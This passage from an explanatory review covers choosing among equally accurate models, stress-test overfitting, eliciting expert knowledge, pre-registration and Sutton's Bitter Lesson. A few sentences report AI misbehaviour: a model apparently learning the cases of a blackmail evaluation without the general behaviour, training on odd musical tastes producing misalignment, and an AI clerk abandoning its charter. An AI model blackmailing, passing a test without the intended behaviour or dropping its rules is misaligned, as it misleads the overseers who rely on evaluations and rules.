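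These expectations can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic and asks it only arithmetic questions, so all its answers are right. The same user assumes that the stronger model can do all mathematics. If the user asks it equal numbers of questions about arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, a third of its answers are wrong.

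To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared the answers of eight models with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. Let b be the expected probability of a correct answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Each case scores

y·b + α·(1 − y)·(1 − b),

and the researchers divide the total by the highest score possible. The weight α determines how much misplaced trust matters. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α).

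With α = 1 (a 50% threshold), GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. With α = 99 (a 99% threshold), it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers. The scores imply that people would give the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right.

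The difference is therefore small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs, using BERT's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs. The study also didn't measure how the models performed on tasks that people chose. It supports the claim that people's expectations are predictable more strongly than the claim that stronger models do worse in practice. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, date from around 2023. Models and people's experience of them have changed since then, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

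The approach still suggests another way to choose between equally accurate models, because the one whose mistakes users can anticipate is usually safer. In one of the study's examples, Llama-2 correctly answered a question about which position a football player ended up in, then failed on a nearly identical one. A user who had seen only the correct answer would have had little reason to check the wrong one.

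### Overfitting to a known stress test

Choosing the highest score from many candidates favours luck as well as quality. Suppose that 50 models would each get 70% right on an unlimited stress test, but the developer has only 100 cases. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will be around 80%, so the chosen model will appear about ten percentage points better than it is. Its score on a fresh set of cases would probably be closer to 70%.

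A model's performance on new cases of the same kind does not show whether it will pass a different test. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 BERT predictors on whether one sentence follows from another, using stress tests that introduced spelling mistakes, negations, irrelevant phrases and other complications. Two versions of the same test usually ranked the predictors similarly, but correlations between scores on different tests were usually below 0.3. A developer who picks the predictor that copes best with spelling mistakes therefore learns little about how it handles numbers.

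Training on the stress test is riskier than using it to choose a model, because training can adjust millions of weights to fit the particular cases, while choosing among 50 finished models allows only 50 outcomes. A trained model may learn those cases without learning the general behaviour they were meant to represent, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to Anthropic's blackmail test. A developer who uses one set of cases for training and another for selection should keep a third, preferably of a different design, for the final check.

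A fixed public benchmark is especially easy to overfit, because many developers choose and adjust their models using the same cases. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that shared methods for building stress tests may be more useful than shared tests. A hospital, for example, could write test cases based on its own patients, cameras and working routines, and update the cases as these change.

### When no candidate passes

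Several modest requirements can together rule out every candidate. If 20% of models pass each of five unrelated tests, only about one in 3,000 will pass all five. Training thousands of models may be practical with small decision trees but not with large language models.

Even if none of the trained models meets a requirement, it may still be possible to meet. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records. They wanted to know whether the models relied on when staff had ordered tests, since such routines differ between hospitals. When they shifted the recorded times of day and removed some of the less relevant blood tests, performance became worse and more variable. Yet in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time information did equally well on ordinary held-out data. In this case, the developer could meet one requirement, not using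 the time of day, by removing an input instead of training more models with different random seeds.

If training a model to meet the requirement lowers held-out accuracy, the data may contain a shortcut or the expert may be wrong, as in the ink example. The model may also be too simple to do what people want, or two requirements may conflict.

Developers should set the minimum acceptable score before seeing the results, because otherwise it is tempting to accept whichever model scores best. The best of the 50 ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images would probably still misclassify about three quarters of them, so a developer whose users send in such images should reject all 50.

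## Why expert knowledge and researchers' beliefs are hard to integrate

A developer can set a minimum score for a stress test only after someone has defined the model's desired behavior precisely enough to test it. Published research often neglects this step, explaining at length what an algorithm does with an expert's answers but saying little about how the researchers obtained them.

### What papers report about their experts

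*A Survey of Domain Knowledge Elicitation in Applied Machine Learning* (Kerrigan, Hullman and Bertini, 2021) covers 28 papers from 1995 to 2020 in which researchers questioned experts to improve a model. It identifies 73 "elicitation paths" in these papers, each a distinct combination of why the researchers asked, what kind of knowledge they sought, how they asked and how they used the answers. Interviews with doctors count as two paths if researchers use them both to define a task and to choose its features.

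For 24 of these paths (33%), the paper did not say how the researchers had obtained the knowledge. For 55 (75%), it mentioned no check on the answers, such as a majority vote among several experts. For 56 (77%), the researchers did not account for unreliable answers, for example by treating each answer as correct only with some probability. For 23 (32%), there was no well-defined use for what the expert said, so the researchers had to decide for themselves how to use it.

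Researchers allowed for mistakes in an expert's answers mainly when those answers went straight into the model's structure or parameters. This group of 28 paths includes 15 of the 17 that allowed for mistakes. But for 15 paths in the same group, the researchers did not describe how they had asked their questions. Only five of the 28 papers mentioned that experts might have cognitive biases, and only one named an established protocol, Delphi.

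These percentages describe only a sample of the field. Kerrigan and colleagues searched Google Scholar, followed references and asked for suggestions on social media, aiming for variety rather than completeness. They counted paths, so a paper with many paths has more influence on the percentages. They also had to count anything a paper didn't report, such as checking the experts' answers, as not done. That is a reasonable choice, since readers can't judge a constraint if they don't know where it came from. A bigger limitation today is that only five of the papers used neural networks.

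*What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024), a newer review, covers 112 papers, nearly all with a phrase such as "domain expert" in the title. It found that 51 gave no criteria for who counted as an expert or a non-expert. For 29, the reviewers could not work out a definition even from context. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Experts mostly supplied labels and facts or checked results, and only four cases involved them in deciding what the system should predict and how people should use it. Only 18 papers included experts in more than one phase of the work.

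Papers that mention experts in their titles probably take more care over them than most papers do, so the field as a whole may do worse. Díaz and Smith did not repeat the earlier survey's measurements, so the two reviews do not show whether practice has improved.

### One remark, several models

After a remark has been carefully recorded, an engineer still has to decide how to use it. Chen and colleagues distinguish remarks about the subject in general from remarks about particular cases. An engineer can respond to either kind by changing the data, the loss or the set of models that training can produce. The table gives an example of each combination.

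| | Change the data | Change the loss | Change the possible models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about the subject | Add rotated copies of images, because rotation should not matter | Penalise unequal treatment of two groups | Let the expert edit the curves of a simple model |
| Remark about cases | Have the expert label chosen cases | Make some mistakes cost more than others | Add a feature that separates cases the model confuses |

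Engineers can act on the same expert remark in different ways. Suppose a public official wants a project's chance of funding to rise with the population it serves. An engineer could add or remove examples until the data show this pattern, penalise the model when it departs from the pattern, or allow only models that are monotonic in population. Only the last option guarantees the pattern.

Chen and colleagues also imagine a lawyer who reviews a model that predicts reoffending and says that some factor "usually has limited importance". They suggest that the engineer could generate data in which the factor is unrelated to the outcome, or could penalise the model's gradient with respect to that factor. The earlier model with surgical ink shows how much this choice matters. In that model, x1 is a noisy reading of the lesion and x2, the ink, matches the target exactly. Suppose a doctor says the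 same of the ink, and three engineers act on the remark.

| Response to the remark | w1 (lesion) | w2 (ink) | Error on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| For each original example, add one with random ink | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Add the penalty λ·w2², with λ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Delete the ink from the inputs | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Each engineer could claim to have followed the doctor's advice. The engineers who kept the ink could also have reached quite different weights. Either nine generated examples for every original one or a λ of about 10 would reduce w2 to 0.05. The doctor said "limited" without giving a number, so the engineers decided how much the ink should count, perhaps without noticing that this was a medical judgement.

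The remedy, as in prior elicitation, is to show the expert what her answers imply. For a case with ink but nothing suspicious in the lesion (x1 = 0, x2 = 1), the three altered models predict 0.29, 0.33 and 0. The doctor can say which prediction is acceptable much more easily than she can choose a λ.

Some remarks are too vague for this. If the lawyer says only that she has "a general sense of what the model should not do", Chen and colleagues suggest asking her to compare pairs of cases, or letting her edit the model directly if it is simple enough. They leave open how to decide which kind of change suits a given remark, for which there is no established method. They also leave open how to combine the views of experts who contradict one another, since any rule for doing so favours some of them. An expert may also say that nobody should use a model for the task. Chen and colleagues take this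 objection seriously but leave it out of their scheme, because no change to the data, the loss or the parameters would answer it.

### Tacit knowledge and scarce time

Experts can also do things that they cannot explain. This ability is called tacit knowledge, which Díaz and Smith, using a phrase from the 1980s, describe as what an expert "does not know he knows". The radiologist whose written rules matched only 18 of his own 30 diagnoses had a lot of tacit knowledge. Asking him for more rules might not have helped, because he would first have had to notice what he was doing.

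Researchers can sometimes learn about tacit knowledge by watching experts work. Díaz and Smith mention a study that recorded medical experts' eye movements as they looked at images, and another in which clinicians made decisions about simulated sepsis cases from experience instead of following guidelines. Both methods record what experts do without requiring them to say why. But an engineer who has only the recordings still has to work out which rules the experts use, because many rules fit the same decisions.

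Experts' limited time is another obstacle. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with four data scientists who build language-processing models at a technology company. One got about an hour a week with the experts. Another, who worked on legal texts, couldn't tell how to turn the lawyers' explanations into a specification because the lawyers assumed so much background knowledge. This data scientist asked them to change each text as little as possible until its label changed, and then to discuss why. The edits showed which parts of the text mattered without anyone having to state a general theory.

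Park and colleagues then built Ziva, a program in which people sort examples into concepts and justify each example's label in one of five ways. They tested it on restaurant reviews so that almost anyone could serve as the expert. Twelve people each sorted ten reviews into their own categories. Fleiss' kappa for their agreement on the topics was 0.58. The researchers then tried to fit three new reviews into each person's categories and succeeded in only 25 of 36 attempts. One lawyer's account of contract law would probably leave more gaps than one person's account of restaurants.

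In a larger online test, 88 people justified labels for reviews. Those who highlighted the important words felt more successful than those who shortened the review or who marked separately what each word described and how. The highlighters also reported more stress than people using three of the other methods. Seven data scientists then ranked the results by usefulness. They put separate marking first, with 30 points, and highlighting last, with 12.5.

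The evidence on mental load is weak, since reported mental demand did not differ clearly between the five methods. The overall difference in how successful participants felt narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). Still, a research team that chose its method by asking experts which one went well could easily get the least useful answers.

Language models might take over some of the interviewing. *Data Therapist* (2025) presents a program that examines an expert's data set and asks questions about it to bring out tacit knowledge. Its developers tried it with pairs of experts in computer security, molecular biology and accounting. The program is meant to help people design charts, so it is still unclear whether the experts' answers would improve a predictive model.

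### Expectations that researchers do not state

Researchers also have expectations that often go unrecorded. Hullman and colleagues argue in *The worst of both worlds* that these expectations define what counts as success in machine learning. Suppose an image classifier recognises objects by texture because texture predicts the labels in both the training and held-out images. The classifier does what its training objective rewards, but it fails on a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Researchers will say that it learned a shortcut. It failed only by the standard that object recognition should depend on shape, which nobody had put into the objective or the test.

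Leaving the standard unstated makes claims hard to refute. A typical paper reports that a new method reaches a certain accuracy on a benchmark. If the method later fails on other data, its inventors can reply that they claimed only the benchmark score. Hullman and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely describe their population precisely enough for anyone to draw a second sample, so new observations cannot contradict the score. The paper may also call the task "reading comprehension", even if a model can answer many of the questions without using the passage, and readers will remember this broader claim although the evidence doesn't support it.

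A refutable version would be, for example, "Accuracy will stay above 80% on English news articles published next year, and will fall to the level of guessing if we remove the passage."

According to Hullman and colleagues, original claims have failed when researchers collected a fresh sample. The outcome was milder in the best-known attempt, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set by repeating the procedure behind the old one. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, so most claims that one model was better than another still held. Researchers who had stated in advance whether their claim was about accuracy or ranking would have known whether the new result counted against it.

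Hullman and colleagues compare this with social psychology, where researchers often predict the direction of an effect but not its size. Such a prediction is hard to refute because many results would confirm it. A clinician's belief that survival falls as a tumour grows has the same weakness.

### Whether the interpreters should supply the constraints

If the data cannot settle which model to learn, further constraints are needed. Hullman and colleagues write that the most natural source of these is "the human who assesses and interprets the results". There is a good case for this, because these people notice when a model with a high score behaves absurdly, and such observations often lead to progress in machine learning. For example, when someone shows that tiny changes to an image fool a classifier, others redesign the training to prevent it.

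But these people can be wrong. The clinicians who judged rules about intensive-care patients spotted misleading patterns in the coma scores but underestimated the danger of high urea nitrogen. Data can expose some mistakes, as they did when researchers reversed the constraints in the prostate cancer study. Data cannot expose mistakes in the two-feature model, and human judgement has the most influence in such cases.

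Researchers may also want a particular answer. Hullman and colleagues describe how researchers interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of their own hypotheses, often without realising that they are doing anything improper. A 2017 study by Hofman and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on the way the question is framed. Their predictions of whether a social media message would get at least ten re-posts were close to 100% accurate, but their predictions of the number of re-posts, using the same data and model specification, explained only about 35% of the variation. Few messages get ten re-posts, so a program that always answers "no" would also be very accurate. Someone who wants to show that popularity is predictable can report only the first figure.

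Researchers have the same freedom when they choose stress tests. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each of five unrelated tests is equally likely to favour either one. A researcher who chooses the test after seeing the results can report a win for the preferred model 97% of the time, because that model loses all five only once in 32 times. Each test might be sensible, and the researcher might sincerely believe that the chosen one matters most.

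The proposal from Hullman and colleagues is therefore more convincing for requirements than for beliefs. People can partly decide what they want a system to do, though a researcher cannot decide this for the patients or borrowers whom the system will affect. But their beliefs do not determine whether the ink predicts cancer at another hospital, so an interpreter's belief about this is a good reason to run a test and a poor reason to skip it. If someone proposes a constraint after seeing a failure, it also needs checking on data other than those that suggested it.

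### Writing down plans and predictions first

Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics use pre-registration to address choices made after the fact. They file a dated plan before they analyse the data, so that readers can compare it with the published study. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts this to machine learning in two steps. Before training, researchers record the question, the outcome to predict, the features, how they will split and transform the data, the measure of success and the models for comparison. After training but before touching the test data, they record the final model and its settings, say whether they have seen the test data, and report any departures from the first plan.

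Six PhD students tried the procedure in 90-minute sessions, predicting depression from a survey of American school pupils. The survey contained 12 possible outcome variables, and each could be used either to sort pupils into classes or to predict a number, so there were 24 versions of the problem before anyone chose a measure of success. Several students would probably have tried both approaches and kept the one that looked better, but the form required them to choose one in advance. One student came to prefer another way of filling in missing values during training but kept to the registered one.

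Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure. But when asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three described steps that would reuse the test data. Two of these three thought it should be possible to keep revising the registration, which would defeat its purpose.

This is weak evidence that pre-registration works. There was no comparison group, and the researchers sat in on the sessions and reminded students to commit themselves. The study shows that students can use the form and that many need more training to see its point. Hofman and colleagues also acknowledge that a researcher can register a poor measure of success or an unrepresentative data set. Even if pre-registered papers are better, that may only be because careful researchers choose to pre-register.

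Their form has a more basic limit here, because it records what researchers plan to do and not what they expect to find. To expose their unstated expectations, researchers would also have to write down predictions such as "I am 90% sure that removing the ink will lower accuracy by less than two points." Colleagues could use many such predictions to judge how far to trust a researcher's beliefs, much as Cooke's method uses seed questions. The records would also show when a result surprises a whole field. For instance, a developer would hardly have predicted that training on odd musical tastes could make a language model misaligned.

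A single wrong prediction proves little, because experiments are noisy. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose machine learning experiments, also asks them to predict an experiment's score. Guessing that each new experiment would match the best score so far gave an error of 0.561. The researchers ran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds and estimated from the results that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, more than a third of the simple guess's error. Researchers who record a prediction should therefore also state how many runs they will use to judge it.

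Other recent work tests whether a stated reason has predictive value. *Predictive Credit* (2026) measures how much an AI research agent's explanation improves forecasts of an experiment's numerical result. This is a good test for human beliefs too. If a doctor's reason for distrusting the ink doesn't help anyone predict what happens when the ink is removed, it adds nothing to the instruction alone. So far, this research has concentrated on AI systems, and it does not show that researchers who record their expected results build better models.

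### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton would consider much of this effort misplaced. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that AI researchers have spent seventy years repeating the mistake of building what they know about a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress levels off, and general methods that can use far more computation overtake these programs. These methods are search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

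Chess is one of his main examples. Many researchers wanted programs to understand the game as strong players do, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed a similar course. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from human games. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 100 games to 0. Statistical learning also displaced hand-designed rules and features in speech recognition and computer vision.

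Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but argues that its advantage fades as computers get cheaper. This gives a research team a practical reason to hesitate before paying for expert knowledge. An hour with a lawyer will still be expensive in ten years, while the computation that might replace it will cost less.

But Sutton's lesson is strongest where computation also produces new evidence, as it does in the board games. A program can play as many games as it needs, and the rules determine who won each one. If it wrongly rates a move as safe, it will play the move, lose, and learn from the loss. A hospital cannot experiment like that on pneumonia patients with asthma, so more computation will not show how they would fare without intensive care.

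### No free lunch, and why simplicity helps

General methods also have inductive biases. The mathematician David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no learner does better on average than any other on unseen inputs if every way of labeling the inputs is equally likely, a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem. For example, three yes-or-no features allow eight inputs. If the training data give the labels of five, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the other three. Whatever a learner predicts for those three, it gets all of them right under one of the eight labelings, two right under three, one right under three and none right under the last. On average it gets half of them right, the same as guessing.

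A learner can therefore beat guessing only if some labellings are more likely than others and its bias favours the likely ones. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and almost all of these have no pattern, so it may offer less support than it seems to for the argument that experts are needed to identify the likely labellings.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that real-world data are much simpler than most conceivable data, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Most conceivable data are about as complex as they could be. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten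 bits. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models favoured simple sequences even before training.

If they are right, one broad bias towards simplicity can serve many subjects, and engineers need less specialist knowledge than the theorem suggests. This both supports and counters Sutton's argument, because his general methods do depend on a bias, but researchers may not have to collect it from experts.

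However, a model that prefers simple patterns won't necessarily use the pattern people intended, as the two-feature model and the collages of four pictures showed. The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues explains why general methods predict so well on data like their training data. It gives much less reason to expect that two models with the same score will behave alike on other kinds of data.

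### Where recent evidence favours each side

Results from ordinary held-out data mostly support Sutton's view. The clinicians' constraints in the prostate cancer study and the language model's prior for New York house sales improved predictions only when training data were scarce. General methods may even replace researchers' hunches. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models can predict from written summaries which of two research ideas will work better, and reports that specialised models could surpass human experts at this.

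Human knowledge helps more when a model faces data unlike its training data. Deleting the rules that clinicians distrusted improved predictions for later intensive-care patients, and human similarity judgements helped vision models with pictures unlike those in training. The result on pictures only partly contradicts Sutton, because the researchers collected people's judgements as data for the models to learn from, rather than writing rules about animals or furniture.

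The bitter lesson hardly applies to requirements. If a regulator forbids a bank to use an applicant's neighbourhood, more data will only help the model exploit that information more accurately, so the bank will need the constraint even more. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but people still had to specify the rules and what counts as winning.

Computation changes how people can impose their requirements. Instead of designing a special structure for each one, a developer can describe it in words and let a language model learn from the description. OpenAI's written criteria for good traits improved a model on most other tests of safety and usefulness, which a monotonicity constraint could not have done. However, nobody can be sure what the model has learned from the words. In the experiment with the AI clerk, a few contradictory examples made the model stop following its charter in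 most cases, while a tree with a hard constraint would have followed its rule regardless of the examples.
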